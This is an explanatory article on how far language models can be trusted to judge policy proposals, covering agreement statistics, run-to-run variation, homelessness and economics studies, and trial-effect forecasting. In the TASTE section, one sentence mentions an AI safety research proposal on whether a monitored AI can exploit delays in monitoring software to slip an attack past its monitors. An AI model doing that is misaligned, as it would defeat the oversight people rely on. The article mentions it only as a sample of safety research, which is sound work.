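# How reliable language models are as judges of public policy proposals

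## What a policy judgment consists of and how it can be checked

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests in writing. Officials, charities and researchers now use language models to judge policy proposals. A policy proposal is a text, such as a bill, draft rule or option paper, that recommends that a public body take a stated action. The technique comes from AI developers, who give one model a set of criteria and have it grade another model's answers. A model used this way is called a model judge. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), this costs less and takes less time than human grading. Most tests of model judges use chatbot answers, exam-style questions and summaries. Policy proposals are harder to grade because "is this a good policy?" combines several questions, and only some of them have answers that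 anyone could look up, even years later.

In an invented example, a British city council publishes a twelve-page paper recommending a charge of £8 on every car that enters the city centre on a weekday, with the money going to buses. The paper predicts that traffic in the centre will fall by 15%.

That prediction is a factual claim, though it can only be checked later. New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. CBS News' *Gov. Kathy Hochul, NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrate 1 year* gives the transport authority's figures from a year later, which show 11% less traffic in the zone and 27 million fewer cars entering it. More expensive fuel or a weak economy could also reduce traffic, so an evaluator wants the treatment effect, which is the change the policy caused compared with what would have happened without it. Dezeen's *"Congestion pricing works"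 in New York City say officials* quotes an estimate of this kind from the Regional Plan Association, a New York planning group, that delays were 25% lower than expected without the charge.

Courts can also settle whether the council may lawfully bring in the charge. A US appeals court rejected two suburban counties' claims that the New York toll is discriminatory and restricts the right to travel, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. Colon (2026) reported in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* that the federal government's separate attempt to end the toll was still on appeal in November 2026. An evaluator who reads the proposal in its first week therefore has to predict how courts will rule as well as how traffic will change. Workability is easier to check, because engineers can test whether the cameras read number plates and bus managers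 can say whether they have the drivers.

Who gains and who loses is again a matter of fact, at least once somebody has surveyed who drives into the centre and what they earn. How to weigh the gains against the losses is something else. Suppose drivers on half the national median income would lose £1 million a year between them, while drivers on twice the median, who value the faster journey more than the £8, would come out £1.5 million ahead. Simple addition leaves the city £0.5 million better off. But a pound matters more to a poorer household, and the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, has a formula for that:

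weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size. The poorer drivers get a weight of 2^1.3, about 2.46, and the richer ones 0.5^1.3, about 0.41. The loss now counts as £2.46 million and the gain as £0.61 million, so the same charge leaves the city £1.85 million worse off. Any exponent above roughly 0.3 would make the total negative. A review of international estimates of how fast an extra pound loses value as income rises supports the figure of 1.3. A reviewer can check a model's multiplication, but no measurement can establish that a council should add up welfare rather than refuse every scheme that makes poor drivers worse off, because that choice depends on values.

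UK government analysts must show weighted and unweighted totals side by side, and they may not reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold. Decision makers judge value for money, and this "balanced judgement" also takes in risk, the public finances and benefits that nobody can price. So even the government's long appraisal manual gives no single correct number for a model judge to reproduce.

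A reader can also assess the paper itself by asking whether its sources exist, whether the 15% follows from them, and whether it deals with the obvious objection that cars will move to the ring road. Much of this can be checked, but it doesn't settle whether the council should introduce the charge, because the quality of the paper doesn't determine the quality of the scheme. A model judge that receives only the twelve pages has to rely on the paper's argument alone.

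### How a model judge works

The user sends the model a single text containing the proposal, the question and usually some criteria. The model may return a score, such as 7 out of 10, choose the better of two proposals, or fill in a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to measure AI laws' relevance and alignment with policy aims, but not their effectiveness or desirability. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a looser approach, used in a small project that assumed policy problems have no single right answer. The model criticised a draft crime strategy in the roles of imaginary stakeholders, revised the draft and repeated the process. RAND regards the results as a starting point for discussion.

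Asking a model to choose between two options can produce a clearer preference than asking it to score each one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 pairs of answers of similar quality. When the models scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. When asked to choose between the answers, they usually picked one, often firmly. A council officer who asks a model which of two charging schemes is better will likewise tend to get a winner, even if the schemes are about equally good.

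The officer may also get a different winner the next day. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token, the same request can produce different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one open model produced 80 different texts when given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts continued to diverge from there.

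The texts differ because a server handles many users' requests together, and the number it handles at once changes the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines made all 1,000 texts identical by fixing the order of the additions. In a separate timing test with a smaller model, this increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. When a model judge writes out its reasons before its verdict, one different token early on can lead to different reasons and sometimes to a different verdict.

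### Reliability and validity

Reliability, in the narrow sense, means that the same input yields the same verdict. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. On about three pairs in ten the verdict never changed, while on a similar share more than a fifth of the runs went against the majority. These are old, cheap models, and the pairs were deliberately close. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so the 13.6% reflects both chance and sensitivity to order. Larger models show the problem too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the most consistent judge on one set of chatbot conversations, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

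How much this variation between runs matters depends on how the scores are used. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade the same samples ten times. The average scores varied little compared with the gap between the best and worst systems, but by about as much as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. A council with forty proposals could trust such a judge to separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, but not to distinguish fourth place from fifth. Repeating the judgment helps. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

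A verdict is valid if it is right, and a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 model judges, including leading models of April 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge would pick whichever came first about half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across runs, where 1 is perfect, but its picks missed the even split by 19 percentage points. A test that only repeated the same question would have ranked it among the best judges. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, missed the even split by less than half a point, so the fault is not common to all model judges.

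### Checking against experts

To check whether a verdict is right, an evaluator needs a reference standard to compare it with. Evaluators usually use the verdicts of a panel of people qualified in the field and report the percentage of agreement, which makes the model look more reliable than it is.

Suppose an expert and a model each sort 100 proposals into "endorse" and "reject". The expert endorses 70, the model endorses 80, and they agree on 74. Two people who endorsed at those rates at random, without reading a page, would both endorse 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of the proposals and both reject 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. They would agree on 62%. Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement above that level, as a share of the most that was available:

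kappa = (0.74 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, the kappa of 0.32 is less misleading than the raw agreement of 74 out of 100. The expert and the model both endorsed 62 proposals and both rejected 12, but the model also endorsed 18 of the 30 proposals the expert rejected. A model that endorsed every proposal would still have agreed with the expert 70 times, with a kappa of zero.

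Real judges show the same gap. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 tasks in fields such as mathematics and coding where one answer is objectively better, Norman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 81% of the time, for a kappa of 0.61. Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B did so 66% of the time, for a kappa of 0.28. Llama ranked twentieth of the 21 judges on this test, though it had ranked fifth on another built on human preferences between chatbot answers. A judge's good agreement with people on one kind of material is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another, and none of these tests contained policy proposals.

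When judges give scores, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores any constant difference between them, so if a model gives every proposal two points more than the expert does, the correlation is 1 even though the two never agree. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a milder case with Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked short science answers against checklists of ten points. Its totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, but it credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and overlooked 0.1% of those that were there. An office that used such a judge to decide which proposals pass would pass too many, and could not tell this from the correlation.

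This check shows less when the experts disagree with one another. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorted chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. On the hardest category, a model judge agreed with an expert at a kappa of 0.52, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.54. The judge could hardly have done better, but nobody can tell from those numbers whether it was as good as an expert or whether the categories were too vague for anyone. Experts agreed more in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), where the judges' agreement reached 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of five experts' agreement with one another.

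If two experts are each right about 85% of proposals and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other about 75% of the time. A model that is always right will agree with either of them 85% of the time, but a model that copies one expert's every error will agree with that expert 100% of the time, so checking against that expert would score the copy higher than the perfect model. Averaging several experts' scores removes some of the noise, but makes it harder to compare the model with individual experts. The model judge in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) tracked the average human score better than the human raters tracked each other, probably because averaging smoothed out individual quirks that still affected the comparisons between raters.

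Disagreement isn't always a sign of error, either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that one item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. Two transport economists who differ over the congestion charge may accept the same traffic forecast but weigh the effect on poor drivers differently. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) avoids this problem by using proposals on subjects where experts agree, such as vaccination, water fluoridation and free trade. The paper adds that consensus doesn't guarantee correctness and may change. This approach also restricts the test to questions on which a council would least need advice.

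### Checking against outcomes

A model's prediction can be checked against a measured result instead of experts' opinions. If the model predicted a 15% fall in traffic and a sound evaluation finds 4%, the prediction was wrong even if experts agreed with it.

Checking judgments against outcomes has mostly practical drawbacks. Results take years, exist only for adopted policies, and often lack a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. New York's traffic figures may well be in recent models' training text, so asking whether the New York charge would work could test their memory. For this reason, some researchers ask for forecasts of trials whose results nobody has published yet. Outcomes also settle only the factual parts of the judgment, so even a flawless record on traffic would not show how much weight to give drivers on half the median income.

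A single outcome says little about how well a model estimates probabilities. If a model gives a congestion charge an 80% chance of cutting traffic and traffic rises, the estimate may still have been sound, since it allowed a one in five chance of failure. With many forecasts, one can check the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the policies it gives an 80% chance should work. Good judgment requires calibration, but a model can be calibrated without assessing individual proposals. If 70% of policies succeed, a model that answers "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

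Human appraisers have a long record of overly optimistic forecasts. The UK government tells its analysts to expect costs and timetables to overrun and benefits to fall short, to measure how far past forecasts missed, and to correct new ones by that amount. The same method would work for a model judge, provided someone keeps its old forecasts.

### Changing something that should not matter

The remaining check is to change a detail that has no bearing on the merits, such as the order of two proposals, the author's name or the phrasing of the request, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the two answers was wrong. Yagubyan put the same question in two equivalent wordings and found that the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. The check is fast and inexpensive, and it requires neither experts' verdicts nor the policy's results. It works even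 on questions of value, which have no right answer but which a judge should still answer consistently.

Testing whether a verdict survives harmless edits can reveal faults but can't show that a judge is reliable, because a judge that gives every proposal 7 out of 10 would always pass. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests edits that should change the verdict. Seven model judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Harmless edits, such as reordering clauses, left the verdict unchanged 94.5% of the time. Edits that made a claim stronger or broader changed it only 31.9% of the time, and deleting a hedge, which in a policy proposal would be like turning "may cut traffic" into "cuts traffic", changed it 21% of the time.

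People also have to decide which edits are harmless. Chen and colleagues had three people read every pair of sentences. The three nearly always agreed about changes of format or tone, but not about added explanatory phrases. In one batch of 46, one reader thought the extra phrase changed the claim in 32 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. The researchers dropped that type of edit from the test. Deciding which edits are harmless is even harder with a policy paper, because the name of the organization that wrote it may be irrelevant to the argument but still a fair reason to check the figures more carefully.

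## Models compared with experts: homelessness policy, economics research and AI safety proposals

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with experts on homelessness policy by giving both the same choices. It uses 170 scenarios, and in each, a non-profit organisation must choose among four policies. Forty scenarios each are set in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, a small city in Indiana. The other ten don't specify a city.

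In the first Barcelona scenario, the city has €24 million of European recovery money for urgent housing. The non-profit can back 92 container homes on a central site, the purchase of ordinary flats in neighbouring towns, 600 rent vouchers combined with job coaching, or a community land trust with 50 cooperative apartments and urban farms. A sensible city might do any of these, so the test shows how a model chooses among plausible options but doesn't show whether it would notice a bad one.

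GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote nearly all the scenarios, including the policy options. The researchers gave it an example they had developed with experts, then removed duplicates and corrected errors in its output. GPT-4.1 was also one of the six models that later chose between the policies, so it was partly judging its own work.

The human judges were practitioners or scholars who work with local charities in Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, and there was no expert for Macau. Each expert ranked the four policies in ten scenarios from their own city and in the ten that name no city. The researchers told the experts that there was no correct answer and asked them to use their ethical views as well as their local knowledge. A revision in January 2026 added a second expert's rankings of the local scenarios, according to Le Coz and colleagues. The table gives the results from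 the first version, which had one expert for each of the three cities.

| Scenarios | Judges compared | Same first choice | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannesburg | GPT-4.1 and the local expert | 5 of 10 | 0.20 |
| South Bend | GPT-4.1 and the local expert | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| No city named | GPT-4.1 and the Johannesburg expert | 2 of 10 | 0.13 |
| No city named | GPT-4.1 and the South Bend expert | 6 of 10 | 0.33 |
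| No city named | The two experts | 4 of 10 | 0.07 |

Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. It is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Four policies form six pairs, so ten scenarios contain 60, and an average tau of 0.10 means that the judges agreed on the order of 33 pairs and disagreed on 27.

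Someone who picked policies at random would match an expert's first choice a quarter of the time. Over ten scenarios, they would match five or more about 8% of the time and six or more about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore probably did better than chance in South Bend, but its result in Johannesburg could be luck. With only ten scenarios, one different answer changes the match rate by ten percentage points.

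The agreement in South Bend was also limited to the first choice. Two judges who share a favourite automatically agree on the three pairs that include it, so the six shared favourites account for 18 of the 33 pairs that GPT-4.1 and the expert put in the same order. If GPT-4.1 named the same favourites when it ranked the options as when it picked one, it agreed with the expert on only 15 of the remaining 42 pairs, compared with about 19 expected by chance. An official using the model would often have got the expert's first choice, but if that option cost too much, the model's ranking of the others would have been no better than chance for choosing a fallback.

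On the scenarios that name no city, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert six times and the Johannesburg expert twice, while the two experts agreed with each other four times. Le Coz and colleagues call it notable that the model agreed with the South Bend expert more often than the experts agreed with each other, but its average agreement with the two experts was also four. These results are equally consistent with a model that is as good as an expert and with one that happens to share an American expert's assumptions. The researchers suspect that each expert filled in the missing context from their own city.

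When the researchers told four other models to take Johannesburg into account, the models' first choices moved closer to the local expert's, even in scenarios that already described the city. Adding such an instruction is easy, but it is a little worrying that the models needed it.

GPT-4.1 and the experts also tended to favour different kinds of policy. The researchers labelled every policy with the human capabilities it protects, using a list by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that runs from staying alive to taking part in political decisions. The experts often favoured policies that help people plan their lives or belong to a community, such as skills training and peer support, while GPT-4.1 leaned towards policies that prevent death, illness and violence. In a South Bend scenario about people living in their vehicles, GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park, while the expert chose grants to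 move them into rooms.

That pattern doesn't hold in a Johannesburg scenario about an open-air drug scene. The expert ranked a surge in policing first, while GPT-4.1 ranked it last and put a supervised site for drug use first, with the explanation that the site "saves most lives". Researchers could measure which of the two prevents more deaths, but how far preventing deaths should outweigh public order is a question of values. The expert's ranking depends on the answers to both questions, so a mismatch with it doesn't show which of them the model got wrong, or whether it got either wrong.

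### A simulated Barcelona

Le Coz and colleagues also compared the choices by their outcomes, but only in simulation. They took three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert favoured different policies, and ran both policies through an agent-based model, a program in which simulated people follow simple rules. The model follows 80 people hour by hour for two months. Each person has 14 needs, including food, shelter and friendship, which grow more pressing over time, and repeatedly chooses the action expected to bring the most relief. A table specifies how much each of 11 actions satisfies each need.

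To introduce a policy, a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the description and changed some numbers in the table. The researchers then ran the program ten times with the changes and ten times without them.

GPT-4.1's choices did better than the experts' choices. In one scenario, the policy it chose raised the average satisfaction of needs such as family and friendship by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the expert's choice lowered it by 0.036. In another scenario, the two policies differed by at most 0.003 on any group of needs. Runs without any policy, which should differ only by chance, varied by up to 0.011 between scenarios, so a difference of 0.003 is too small to show that either policy was better.

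Even the larger gap is weak evidence because of how DeepSeek-R1 converted the policies into numbers. Its instructions required it to change several numbers, typically by 0.01 to 0.03, and to look for the needs that the policy would improve. Every policy therefore had some effect, and the rough size of that effect came from the researchers' instructions rather than from measurements of a real housing programme. The table also has no action for living in a home of one's own, although that is at stake in many of the scenarios. The 11 actions available to a simulated homeless person include visiting a reception centre, begging, stealing food, sleeping on the street and going to prison. A plan to buy flats therefore has to be represented as something else, such as a slightly better reception centre.

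The simulation is useful because it turns a vague claim about a policy into specific numbers that someone who knows Barcelona could dispute. But its results are one model's guesses about policies, so they can't serve as an independent check on another model's choices.

Real decisions make a firmer reference standard, and *Street-Level AI* (2025) used them to test models on a related task, deciding which homeless people should get help first. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the scoring systems that agencies use, and sometimes a negative one. They also predicted poorly who received services. Caseworkers may know things about a person that aren't in the file, so the result is stronger evidence about how models judge individuals than about how they judge policies. It does suggest that general knowledge of homelessness isn't enough to reproduce the decisions of people in the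 field.

### Reviewing economics research

Much policy advice rests on economics papers, so a model that judges the advice has to judge the research too. An organisation called The Unjournal pays experts to review such papers and publishes the results. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) sets out a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reviews 59 papers that the experts have already assessed. The model rates each paper on the same criteria as the experts, including strength of evidence, methods, clarity of writing and relevance to global priorities. It also identifies the main claims and writes a full review.

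Disagreements are easier to interpret with separate ratings than with the homelessness rankings. If a model and a reviewer differ about methods, another economist can look for the error, whereas a difference about relevance to global priorities may only reflect different values.

The model also gives an uncertainty range for each rating. Counting how often these ranges contain the experts' ratings tests the model's calibration. The project's *Grant Proposal* lists calibration, consistency and agreement with experts among the things to measure.

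The human reviews of the 59 papers are public, so GPT-5 Pro may have read some of them in training. Reinstein and colleagues therefore plan a second phase with papers whose reviews are not yet public. Reviewers also predict what tier of journal will publish each paper, and a model can make the same prediction, which gives the study a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers' ratings. The researchers point out that predicting publication is different from recognising quality.

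Models already do reasonably well against that kind of standard. In earlier work described by Reinstein and colleagues, Pataranutaporn and others had four language models rate 1,220 economics papers, and the ratings broadly followed the ranking of the journals. However, telling a top journal's papers from a minor journal's is fairly easy, while a government economist usually has the harder task of choosing between two respectable studies.

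### Choosing between AI safety proposals

Research proposals are closer to policy proposals than the Unjournal's finished papers are, because the judge has to guess what will come of them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. One proposal is to study whether a monitored AI system can use what it observes, such as delays in the monitoring software, to get an attack past its monitors. Each proposal sets out a problem, questions, a method and an expected result, much as an option paper would.

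Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair had the same preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance.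 For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, picking the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%, and nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing would produce. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although both were among the strongest models of mid-2026 at long computer tasks.

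Fable 5 did worse on pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs, much worse than guessing. The models seem to have rewarded the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they had been told not to concentrate on that. In their written reasons, the question appeared to drive 42% of verdicts on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the question from the request raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

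Policy offices could easily run into the same problem. For example, if a model receives a minister's brief on cutting traffic together with three options written by officials, it may favour the option that echoes the brief over one that deals with the cause of the congestion. An office can check for this by asking the model for a second verdict without the brief. It should also swap the order of the options, because this changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points in TASTE.

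Giving the models more help had mixed results. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer, but no other model improved with more reasoning in both formats they tried. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some but not others. Several used the examples as a shortcut, noting which techniques a particular researcher liked and then looking for them in the new proposals. Similarly, a model shown a department's past decisions might become good at imitating that department's habits.

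Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave the humans an advantage, because they could talk to one another and the models could not. One of the test's authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 couldn't search the web. *TASTE* therefore compares fairly quick judgments on both sides. A civil servant who pastes two options into a chatbot before a meeting is asking for a similarly quick judgment, but a model with an hour and access to the literature might do better.

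### Tasks on which models and experts agree

Other tests have found much closer agreement. In the PolicyLLM study, a model judge scored answers against a fixed rubric, and its scores correlated at 0.87 with those of doctoral candidates. When models place party manifestos by political position, their placements correlate with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92.

Both tasks are narrower than judging a proposal's merit. A manifesto that promises lower taxes and fewer regulations contains most of what a reader needs to place it politically. The people who write a good rubric have already decided what matters. Someone judging whether a policy is worth adopting must also decide what matters, and needs evidence that the proposal may not contain. Correlations also tend to be higher when the texts differ widely, as manifestos from opposite ends of politics do.

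The models in TASTE had the same rubric as the researchers. The rubric gave its top mark to work comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher, a standard that helps only a judge who can already recognise such a proposal.

Splitting the judgment into parts may work better. In *Large Language Models as Data Sources* (2025), GPT-4 scored climate and sustainability policies on separate indicators of quality of life. A standard formula then combined the scores into a ranking, which roughly matched the researchers' assessment. They concluded that GPT-4 could supply a starting point for deliberation. This was a weak check because the same team designed the exercise and provided the reference standard. But the method at least lets people choose the criteria and see which score put a policy at the top.

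Models also do well when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and learned from the outcomes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempts in less than half the computing time. Because another AI agent wrote the code, the difference came from the choice of experiments. The model could learn from each experiment whether its last idea had worked, whereas a judge of policy proposals gets no such feedback and may wait years for a result.

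Political economy, which is closer to public policy, shows a similar split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. By analogy, a ministry might get good advice from a model on how to evaluate a bus subsidy, but poor advice on whether buses are the problem to work on.

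All of these tasks require the model to understand what it reads, since a model that misreads a report can judge it correctly only by luck. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a separate RAND study, tested comprehension because offices want models to answer factual questions, combine findings and identify gaps in evidence. People misread too, and some of the disagreements in TASTE disappeared once one researcher pointed out what a proposal actually said. But the expert and GPT-4.1 could both have understood every option perfectly and still disagreed about policing in Johannesburg.

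### Whether expert disagreement explains the gap

Experts also disagree with one another, so a defender of model judges can argue that it is unfair to expect a model to match them. The two homelessness experts shared a first choice in four of ten scenarios, and agreement among the AI safety researchers began barely above chance. In another comparison, two experts' scores for research proposals correlated at only 0.56, and the best model judges did about as well.

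The reply succeeds for the homelessness test. When two experts agree so little, a model's matching one of them six times out of ten can't be counted as a success or a failure. A test would need a much larger panel of experts to tell good judgment from shared taste.

Errors in the human labels account for only a small part of the models' disagreement with them in TASTE. If both sets of human preferences are right equally often and their errors are independent, agreement of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. A judge that matches 60% of them, as Fable 5 did, would be right in about 64% of cases. These were also the easy cases, since the researchers had already removed the pairs on which nobody felt sure.

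The researchers who agreed with the labels had never discussed the proposals with the person who wrote the labels, so one colleague persuading another can't explain the 77% agreement. Discussion alone doesn't explain it either, because agreement between the separate pairs of researchers was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence. It rose only among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these were fewer than one in five of the comparisons. On the rest, the experts didn't agree consistently enough for their judgments to be used to test a model.

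## Predicting the results of new policy trials

When experts disagree, a model's judgments can be checked against trial results instead, provided the model had no earlier access to them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used new trial results to test six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Economists often register a plan before they have results, stating what they will do, to whom, and what they will measure. Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, took such plans from two public registries. One describes a trial of Google's AI tutor in Sierra Leone. The researchers registered it in September 2025 (AEA RCT Registry, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, 2025), and Google published the results in May 2026 (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026).

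Two language models turned each plan into questions without seeing any results. One question was how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would add to the chance that a shop visitor buys something. Vivalt then matched the questions to numbers in the finished papers. Separately, the six models received the plans and questions, with no web access or other tools, and returned an average forecast and a range for each question. Vivalt scored each model only on papers whose results first became public after that model's training cut-off. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the cut-off is 30 April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers, including the one on the Sierra Leone trial.

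These trials measure things as different as maths scores and loneliness, so Vivalt converted the effects into standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) describes how widely individual results spread around their average. On a maths test with an average of 50 and an SD of 10, for example, about two thirds of pupils would score between 40 and 60. The Gemini tutor raised scores by 0.258 SD, which would be 2.6 points on this test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 60% of classmates' old scores. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. By the same conversion, 0.05 SD equals three to four months of schooling, so an error of that size isn't trivial.

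### The size of the errors

Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, so about half of its forecasts were closer than that. Its average error was 0.098 SD because some forecasts missed by much more. Vivalt's main measure, the mean squared error, squares each error before averaging, so one miss of 0.5 SD counts as much as a hundred misses of 0.05 SD. The table compares Astra with two simple rules, one that always predicts no effect and one that predicts the average effect in the other papers.

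| Forecast | Mean squared error, 862 questions | After subtracting chance variation in the trials, 538 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

A trial studies a limited number of people, so its result differs from the true effect partly by chance. The last column subtracts this noise from the forecast errors, and Astra's remaining error is less than half that of the better rule. Asking Astra the same questions again changed its forecasts by only 0.011 SD on average, so randomness in the model's output explains little of the error.

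Both rules are easy to beat because neither uses any information about the policy. An official who knows the research on tutoring could do better than either. To approximate such an official, Vivalt took older trials of 20 kinds of development programme and predicted each result from other trials of the same programme and outcome. After an adjustment for the larger effects in those trials, the mean squared error was 0.035. Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but the two figures come from different trials, and the difference could be due to chance.

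Whether an error of 0.05 SD matters depends on how close the decision is. Suppose an education ministry can spend £50 a pupil on either tutoring or summer classes. It cares only about test scores, and it knows that the summer classes raise them by 0.10 SD. If a model forecasts 0.25 for tutoring and is wrong by 0.05, the true effect is 0.20 or 0.30, and tutoring is the better choice either way. If the forecast is 0.12, the same error means the true effect could be as low as 0.07, and a ministry that relied on the forecast would then pick the worse programme.

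### Whether the stated ranges can be trusted

The models in Vivalt's study also gave a range with each forecast that was meant to contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. The ranges from GPT-5.1, the oldest of the six, contained it only 65.3% of the time.

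Vivalt found that the models' ranges were generally wider on questions where their forecasts were further off, so a user can rely more on forecasts with narrow ranges. If the forecast for tutoring is 0.25 with a range from 0.17 to 0.33, the whole range lies above the 0.10 that summer classes achieve, and the ministry has a good case for tutoring. If the range runs from −0.05 to 0.55, a pilot would be worth paying for first. Vivalt similarly suggests that researchers concentrate on topics where the models' forecasts are uncertain and an answer could change a policy.

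The ranges are for a trial's reported result, which includes chance variation, so a wide range may mean only that the planned trial is small. The ministry would need to ask for a range for the policy's effect itself, and Vivalt's test doesn't show how well calibrated that range would be.

Models do worse on general numerical forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time. Here too, models gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, but not wide enough. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Trial effects are usually small numbers on a scale that the plan describes, which may be why Vivalt's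 models were better calibrated. A council asking what a scheme will cost in pounds shouldn't count on the same accuracy. It should at least state the confidence level it wants, since doing so raised the share of answers inside GPT-5.4's ranges from 68% to 75%.

### Which policies and forecasts the test covers

Of the 39 papers that Vivalt first selected, 37 report randomised experiments. The other two, on phone bans in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with US food aid, compare changes over time in groups affected by a policy with changes in groups that weren't. The results therefore apply mainly to policies that researchers can assign at random to some people, schools or firms. A city-wide congestion charge is harder to test that way, because its effect on traffic depends on everyone facing it at once.

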